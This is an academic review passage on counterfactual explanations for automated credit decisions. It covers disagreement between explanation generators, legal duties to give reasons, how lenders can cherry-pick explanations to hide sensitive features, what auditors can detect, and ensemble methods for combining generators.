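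However, a list of options can leave out important information. Moving to a new job raises the applicant's income but resets his length of employment, so the lender might refuse him again. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation may therefore need to include what must not change. Similarly, the changes that would get him a loan at a high interest rate may not be enough to get him one at a low rate.

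Disagreement between generators also doesn't guarantee that a loan applicant gets useful options. They might point to different features, none of which he can change, or the lender might show him the output of only one generator.

Whether disagreement helps also depends on who chooses the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone involved has the same goal, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A developer debugging a model is in a cooperative setting. If two generators give different features, the developer has more leads to investigate and no reason to hide either result. When a bank refuses a loan, the setting is adversarial, since the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank may want to defend it.

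They argue that a complex classifier has no single true reason for a decision. Tests can rule out an explanation method that ignores the classifier, but can't show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. A bank can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and an outsider will struggle to prove that the choice was wrong. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data, using one common type of classifier.

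The bank also chooses the classifier, which can affect which counterfactuals work. For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

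The strongest reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the full list of irreducible sets is a fact about the classifier, even if no single set is the true reason. An examiner with that list could see what the bank had left out. They argue that an examiner who can query the classifier should ignore the bank's explanations and test the classifier directly for problems such as discrimination. That is good advice for an examiner, but it doesn't explain an applicant's own case to her.

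### Whether agreement shows that explanations are correct

Generators can agree for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. For example, WIT and NICE (basic) usually copy the same real person. If that person has a different phone provider, both will change the phone provider even if the classifier doesn't use it. Generators with the same objective can also miss the same alternatives. In the earlier two-feature example, any two generators that find the exact minimum total change will change only $x_1$, although lowering $x_2$ would also reverse the decision.

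Attribution methods have a similar problem. Mothilal and Tan found that on some datasets, LIME and SHAP largely agreed even though the features they ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision.

A better check uses a classifier whose rule is known. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built three such classifiers and applied SHAP to each one's decision for the case $(1,1,1)$. The last column of the table shows how often a generator would change each feature if it returned every irreducible set once, with changed features set to 0.

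| The system returns 1 if | Irreducible sets | SHAP weights | Change frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ or $A_2$ is 1 | $\{A_1,A_2\}$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 1 | $\{A_1\}$, $\{A_2\}$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| the case is (1,1,1), (1,0,0) or (0,1,0) | $\{A_1\}$, $\{A_2\}$, $\{A_3\}$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

SHAP's weights are the same for all three rules. Under the last rule, changing $A_3$ alone reverses the decision, but its weight is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out. A second method that agreed perfectly with SHAP would also fail to show the effect of $A_3$. Change frequencies distinguish the rules in this example, but only because the imagined generator finds every set.

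Meulemeester and colleagues ran a partial check of this kind, in which explanations based on NICE rarely gave random features any importance. But a trained model can pick up accidental patterns in random features, so when NICE changed one, it may have correctly identified a feature that the random forest used.

Bordt and colleagues found that, on the breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same type of classifier trained on random labels. The explanations may have been correct for both classifiers, but a reader couldn't easily tell from them which one had learned a real pattern.

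Writing the rule by hand removes uncertainty about what a trained model learned. A researcher can list the irreducible sets in advance and calculate two scores for each generator: the share of its change sets that are on the list, and the share of the list that it finds. In the three-feature model by Mothilal and Tan, a generator that returns $\{x_1\}$ and another that returns $\{x_2,x_3\}$ would each get 100% on the first score and 50% on the second. Two generators that both returned $\{x_1,x_2\}$ would agree completely but get zero on both scores. Poor scores on simple rules would be a clear warning about a generator, though good scores wouldn't guarantee good results on a large model.

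### Statements of reasons in law

The law sometimes requires companies to give reasons for automated decisions, but not always in the form of counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues contrast counterfactuals, which show how to get a different result next time, with the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give. Principal reasons justify the decision the lender made, so they may include serious weaknesses that the applicant can't easily fix.

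The US requirement comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The number of reasons isn't fixed, but according to the guidance, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

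Under the guidance, a lender using a credit scoring system can choose as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The first two methods can rank the reasons differently, as the following invented scores show, with a pass mark of 60.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
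|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| Time in job | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Debts | 25 | 19 | 25 |
| **Total** | **55** | **61** | **73** |

Her biggest shortfall is time in her job when she is compared with people who just passed, and income when she is compared with all applicants. A counterfactual generator might recommend paying off some debts instead, if that were the easiest way to gain five points. That would be valid advice, but her debts aren't a weakness under either comparison. A lender that gave only this counterfactual would risk leaving out a principal reason.

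The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The changes listed in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern liability for unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, but not the statement of reasons.

Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's GDPR gave no general right to an explanation, and that the courts would have to settle what it did require. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered part of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information she later received from the assessment company suggested her credit was very good.

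The Court ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise states that this "could" be appropriate, so counterfactual information is a possible way to comply and not a requirement.

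The Court also requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the system used. A single counterfactual about income wouldn't show her that, because it leaves out everything that stayed the same. The Court didn't specify which change a company should report if several would each have changed the result.

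## Selective disclosure, audits and combined explanations

When any one of several changes would have reversed a refusal, whoever explains the decision can choose which change to tell the applicant about. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, Bob uses a model to decide on loans, and it refuses Alice. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. Bob had also found that the model would have accepted Alice if she had been a man, but he did not tell her.

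Bob's explanation was valid, and Alice benefited from it. But a counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged can't show whether changing gender would have reversed the decision. A lender can therefore hide a sensitive feature without lying, as long as at least one valid counterfactual leaves that feature unchanged. A lender choosing among the ten generators in the 40-dataset study could leave out almost any feature.

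### Where a provider can steer an explanation

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, identify six stages at which someone could steer an explanation.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data | Add manipulated cases so that the explanations of the trained model change |
| Model | Build a biased classifier that behaves innocently on the artificial cases LIME and SHAP generate |
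| Case to be explained | Alter an image imperceptibly, so that the explanation changes but the decision doesn't |
| Explanation technique | Switch to a different kind of explanation if the current one reveals an unwelcome pattern |
| Parameters or implementation | Remove sex from the list of features that DiCE may change |
| Randomness | Run the generator again until it returns a convenient explanation |

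They concentrate on technique, parameters and randomness, because the people who issue explanations may have no control over the data or the model. Their illustration is a refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset, which has 14 features. GeCo found no counterfactual for this applicant, and eight other generators changed the following features:

| Generator | Features changed |
|---|---|
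| DiCE | other investments |
| SEDC | bank account |
| CBR | bank account, residence time |
| NICE (sparsity) | residence time, job status, employment time, savings account |
| NICE (proximity) | residence time, job status, employment time, savings account, age |
| NICE (plausibility) | residence time, employment time, savings account, age, home status, occupation, housing expense |
| NICE (basic) | residence time, job status, employment time, savings account, age, home status, occupation, housing expense |
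| WIT | all 14 |

Goethals and colleagues point out that switching generators can bring any feature into the explanation. That is true here only because WIT changes every feature. Leaving a feature out is much easier. For example, seven of the eight generators don't change the applicant's sex, so a lender that wanted to hide the influence of sex could use any of those seven.

Hiding discrimination is the best-studied motive, but Goethals and colleagues describe others. A hiring company could suggest small, practical changes to applicants it likes and nearly impossible ones to older applicants. It could also tell a candidate that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and sell advertising space next to that explanation to a company that teaches Python. Some providers might have good intentions, such as avoiding explanations that reinforce stereotypes.

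People can also choose an explanation carelessly. Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb when explanation methods disagreed, so an odd choice of explanation is weak evidence of bad faith.

### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues (January 2026) define cherry-picking without referring to motives. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that a provider considers and $\mathcal A$ the set of generators, with each random seed counted as a separate generator. The possible explanations for a case $x$ are then

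$$\mathcal E(x)=\{A_f(x)\mid f\in\mathcal F,\ A\in\mathcal A\}.$$

The provider's specification also includes a utility function, which scores each explanation, and a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under that specification.

In their worked example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The provider finds five counterfactuals.

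| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by features | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | temporary | 30 | | | | |
| $e_1$ | €28,000 | M | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| $e_2$ | €30,000 | F | permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| $e_3$ | €26,000 | F | permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| $e_4$ | €35,000 | M | temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
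| $e_5$ | €30,000 | M | permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the provider's rule is to change as few features as possible, $e_1$ comes first, and it changes her gender. Returning any other explanation is then cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues write that the provider picks $e_4$ to avoid changing gender, but according to their table $e_4$ changes it too, and only $e_2$ and $e_3$ leave it unchanged.

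The provider can hide the cherry-picking by announcing a different rule afterwards. Suppose it claims to have minimised Euclidean distance, with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the five candidates. A change of gender or job type counts as 1. The distances for $e_1$ and $e_3$ are

$$\sqrt{0.3^2+1^2}\approx1.044\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{0.1^2+1^2+0.2^2}\approx1.025.$$

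Now $e_3$ comes first, and the explanation doesn't mention gender. Both rules are standard, so an outsider has no obvious reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance".

The new ranking depends on the distance measure and the list of candidates. If the provider had added up the changes instead of using Euclidean distance, $e_1$ and $e_3$ would have tied at 1.3. If its search had missed $e_2$ and $e_5$, the ages would have spanned two years instead of five, and $e_1$ would have come first again (1.044 against 1.122). A provider that can adjust the distance, the scaling and the list of candidates can probably find a defensible rule that selects the explanation it wants.

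However, the definition has a large gap. If a lender decides from the start that its explanations will never change the applicant's gender, $e_1$ is never a candidate, so returning $e_3$ doesn't count as cherry-picking. The applicant still learns nothing about the role of her gender. Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and don't address whether it is fair.

### What an auditor can detect

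Hinns and colleagues tested detection on the Adult census data, using random forests and mainly DiCE's random search. In their scenario, a provider wants to avoid explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. They considered three levels of access.

With full procedural access, the auditor gets the code, the model, the random seeds and the stated rule. The provider runs DiCE with ten seeds for each case and claims to return the nearest of the ten counterfactuals, but it returns the nearest one that doesn't change the three sensitive features. (The printed formula for this secret rule rewards changes to the sensitive features, evidently because of a missing minus sign.) The auditor detects the cherry-picking by rerunning the code for the first ten test cases and finding that some of the returned explanations aren't the nearest.

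If the provider instead claims to minimise the number of changed features, the auditor would find no violations in the same ten cases, because every returned explanation changes as few features as the best candidate. The auditor would find eight violations among the first 100 cases, where the returned explanation changes more features than necessary.

Ten cases were too few to catch the provider reliably. If eight in 100 cases expose the provider, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 42% of the time. At the same rate, a sample of 36 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The comparison also ignored ties. Hinns and colleagues' definition requires a fixed rule for breaking ties, and an auditor who enforced it might have caught the provider in more than eight cases.

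An auditor with partial procedural access lacks some information, such as the seeds, and can only check whether the explanations look unusual. Hinns and colleagues varied the random forest's seed 50 times and DiCE's seed 50 times. They ran each version on the same 500 cases, once letting the search change all features and once preventing it from changing the sensitive ones, for 200 runs in total. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

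This can happen because DiCE's random search tries changing one feature, then two, and so on, and stops at its first success. Excluding some features from the search can steer it away from useless changes. Cherry-picked explanations can therefore score better than honest ones on the usual quality measures.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They report counts and plots but no effect sizes or significance tests, and the counts appear to support a narrower conclusion. If the restriction had no effect, about half the pairs should differ in each direction. With independent runs, a split as uneven as 25 to 75 would occur by chance less than one time in a million. Comparing many runs can therefore reveal the restriction. But an auditor usually sees one set of explanations, and can't tell from its average whether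 the provider restricted the search or had an unlucky seed.

The same runs also give evidence about DiCE's instability, discussed earlier. The average number of changed features varied more with DiCE's seed than with the random forest's, whereas Swamy found that CEM's scores varied more with the network's seed. Proximity and plausibility differed more between DiCE's search methods than between seeds of its random search.

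An auditor with explanation-only access sees only the explanations, for example those that refused applicants received and pooled. Hinns and colleagues prove that this auditor cannot detect cherry-picking unless the possible models and generators are limited, because any explanation could have come from some combination of model and generator.

Knowing the type of model can help. Suppose a model approves women who earn more than €50,000 and men who don't. A refused woman would be told that she should earn more, and a refused man that he should earn less. If the lender had said that its model was linear, they could compare explanations and see that this was false, because in a linear model higher income can't help one gender and hurt the other. They still wouldn't know which explanations the lender had withheld.

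These experiments cover one dataset, one type of classifier and one software library, but the problem with reproducing explanations is more general. Suppose a generator changes gender in 90% of its explanations. Bob can try new seeds until he gets one that leaves gender unchanged, which takes ten runs on average, and then publish his code with that seed. An auditor who runs the code will get the same explanation. This proves that the procedure can produce it, but not that it is typical or that Bob tried only one seed. If the auditor used 20 new seeds instead, about 18 of the explanations would change gender.

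### Showing every counterfactual

The simplest remedy is to give the applicant all the counterfactuals and let her choose. Brughmans and colleagues object that the list may be too long to understand and may reveal the model to competitors.

Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, ran nine generators on one person from the Adult data and got 82 counterfactuals. They argue that a list this long causes choice overload, and cite psychological research in which people chose better from fewer options. The best-known experiments of that kind, by Iyengar and Lepper, involved choices such as which jam to buy and didn't test how well people understand a decision about themselves.

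There is also some evidence for showing several counterfactuals. According to Goethals and colleagues, a 2023 study by Bove and others found that more than one explanation can benefit users in settings such as loan applications. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people shown a single counterfactual tend to generalise from it to unrelated cases and become overconfident. None of this establishes how applicants would cope with a complete list. An experiment could test this by showing refused applicants one counterfactual, three or all of them, and then asking which features had mattered.

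The worry about revealing the model is well founded, at least for simple models. The earlier classifier returns 1 if $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge0.5$. For the case $(1,1)$, the two counterfactuals that change one feature are at about $(0.889,1)$ and $(1,0.5)$, just past the decision boundary. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can draw a line through these points and recover the whole rule. For a linear model with 12 features, 12 suitable points would be enough. A complex model would take far more, but *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* also cautions that counterfactuals can let people copy or game a proprietary model.

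Limiting each applicant to one counterfactual only slows efforts to uncover how the model works, because applicants can pool their counterfactuals. A lender could reveal less by naming the features to change without the exact amounts, but applicants who don't know how much more they need to earn can't plan for it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes a tension between keeping a model hidden and making its explanations useful.

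Both objections concern what applicants see, so they are much weaker against giving the full list to an auditor bound to confidentiality and a short selection to the applicant.

### Fixed rules and outside audits

Hinns and colleagues prefer standards set in advance to quality measures applied afterwards. They recommend that providers disclose every setting and seed, and that a policy determine the seeds so that the provider can't choose them. One option is to declare a set of seeds beforehand and combine the results. They also want providers to state search limits in steps instead of time, because a faster computer would search further in the same time and could return a different explanation.

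Fixing the selection rule in advance would stop the provider in the loan example from switching to distance after seeing the candidates. It would also make it harder to give some groups worse advice than others, since the same rule would apply to everyone. The rule would determine which generator's explanation is used, but the generators could still disagree. A lender that could write its own rule might also choose one that favours the lender.

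Goethals and colleagues therefore want governments to set the standards and the people affected to have a say in them. They don't expect any single method to be best in every situation. In the short term, they would require companies to disclose their method and settings. A public standard could still hide a sensitive feature. For example, if a regulator adopted the common rule that counterfactuals shouldn't change sex or race, applicants wouldn't learn that their gender had mattered, even if every lender followed the rule honestly.

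An outside audit could fill this gap. Brughmans and colleagues suggest that companies document how they chose their data, model, settings and generator, and submit the reasons to a third party. Hinns and colleagues' results suggest that documents aren't enough, because an auditor can check only what the company has disclosed. That supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the model directly. In Alice's case, the auditor could change the gender in her record and see with a single query whether the result changes, whatever Bob had chosen to tell her.

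That check can also fail when the model relies on something closely related to gender, such as occupation, because changing gender alone may then have no effect. An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better-ranked counterfactual, but may have to check every candidate to rule it out.

### Combining several generators

A lender could run several generators and combine the results instead of choosing one. Stępka and colleagues did this with nine generators, including DiCE, CFproto and Wachter and colleagues' method. They explained the decisions of neural networks on four datasets: Adult, German (credit), Compas (criminal defendants) and Fico (credit).

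The procedure first discards counterfactuals that are invalid or change a feature declared off limits. It then scores the rest on three criteria: distance from the original case, distance from the nearest real cases, and the share of neighbouring cases that belong to the desired class. It drops any counterfactual that another one beats on at least one criterion and matches or beats on the others. Finally, it combines the best value on each criterion into an ideal point and returns the counterfactual closest to that point.

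For the person with 82 counterfactuals, 77 passed the validity check, and 59 of those left the off-limits features (race, sex and native country) unchanged. Removing the dominated ones left 13, and the final step selected one that changed only capital gain, from 0 to 17,327. Of the 18 counterfactuals removed for changing an off-limits feature, 17 changed the person's race. Those changes may not have been necessary, but an auditor would want to see them, and the procedure discards them before comparing the remaining counterfactuals.

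The combined method had the best average rank across seven measures on all four datasets. This is unsurprising, because it selects by three of those measures and filters by a fourth. It also draws on nine generators, which nearly guarantees a good result on how often it finds any counterfactual, a fifth measure. It did less well on the number of features changed. The table compares DiCE with three versions of the combined method, which differ only in how they measure distance to the ideal point.

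| Dataset | Features in dataset | DiCE | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11 | 1.65 | 3.34 | 3.22 | 2.97 |
| German | 20 | 1.93 | 6.06 | 4.99 | 4.38 |
| Compas | 10 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 2.44 |
| Fico | 23 | 1.88 | 7.33 | 7.48 | 7.11 |

On the German data, the Manhattan version changed about 1.7 more features per case than the Chebyshev version, although both selected from the same candidates. The combining rule therefore affects the explanation, as the choice of generator did.

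Suppose, for example, that the three criteria are scored from 0 (ideal) to 1. A counterfactual that raises income scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and one that pays off debts scores 0.35 on each. Raising income is closer to the ideal by Manhattan distance, which adds the scores (0.9 against 1.05). Paying off debts is closer by Euclidean distance (0.61 against 0.71) and by Chebyshev distance, which uses only the worst score (0.35 against 0.7).

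Stępka and colleagues chose the method partly because it doesn't ask users for their preferences. But adding the scores gives all three criteria equal weight, which is itself a preference. They simulated users with other weights and found that the combined method was best for about 85% of the weightings on Adult. Users who cared almost entirely about one criterion would have done better with a single generator. No real users took part, and Stępka and colleagues propose studying next whether people make such trade-offs.

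Their method searches for a good compromise without trying to reduce disagreement. In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie (2025) makes agreement an explicit goal and measures it by the size and direction of the recommended changes. His EnsembleMCF method combines counterfactuals from DiCE, NICE, DisCERN and the method of Wachter et al., ranking them by proximity, sparsity and disagreement. His GeneticMCF method searches for new counterfactuals.

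In preliminary results on five health and finance datasets, EnsembleMCF improved agreement without losing proximity or sparsity. GeneticMCF improved proximity and sparsity but did poorly on agreement. Pirie doesn't give figures for these results. EnsembleMCF ranks counterfactuals by agreement, so part of its gain in agreement is expected.

The result of seeking agreement can also depend on which generators are in the group. For the Australian applicant, six of the eight counterfactuals change residence time and three change the bank account, so a vote would put residence time well ahead. But four of the eight come from versions of NICE, and counting NICE only once would tie the two features at three votes out of five. Only WIT changes the applicant's sex, so a majority vote would drop that feature under either count.

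Brughmans and colleagues mention two other ways to summarise counterfactuals. In *Explanation sets* (2022), Fernández, Martín de Diego and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of cases instead of a single one. Most cases in the neighbourhood must meet a chosen condition, such as getting a different decision from the original case. If one generator recommends a raise of $8,000 and another a raise of $9,000, a suitable neighbourhood could include both. The user still has to choose the neighbourhood and the condition. A doctoral thesis on the framework, *Explanation Sets* (2023), presents this as an advantage because people can tailor explanations to their preferences, but in an adversarial setting a lender could do the same.

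Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Morales (2024) use mathematical optimisation to find what they call collective counterfactuals for a group of cases together. These can show which features matter across the group, but they don't reconcile conflicting explanations from two generators for the same applicant.

Brughmans and colleagues suspect that combining counterfactuals may just move the disagreement to the algorithms that combine them. The differences between Stępka and colleagues' three versions suggest the same, but they show only how many features each version changes, not which ones. A direct test would give several combining rules the same candidate counterfactuals for the same applicants, measure how much the features they change overlap, and compare that overlap with chance and with the overlap between the original generators.
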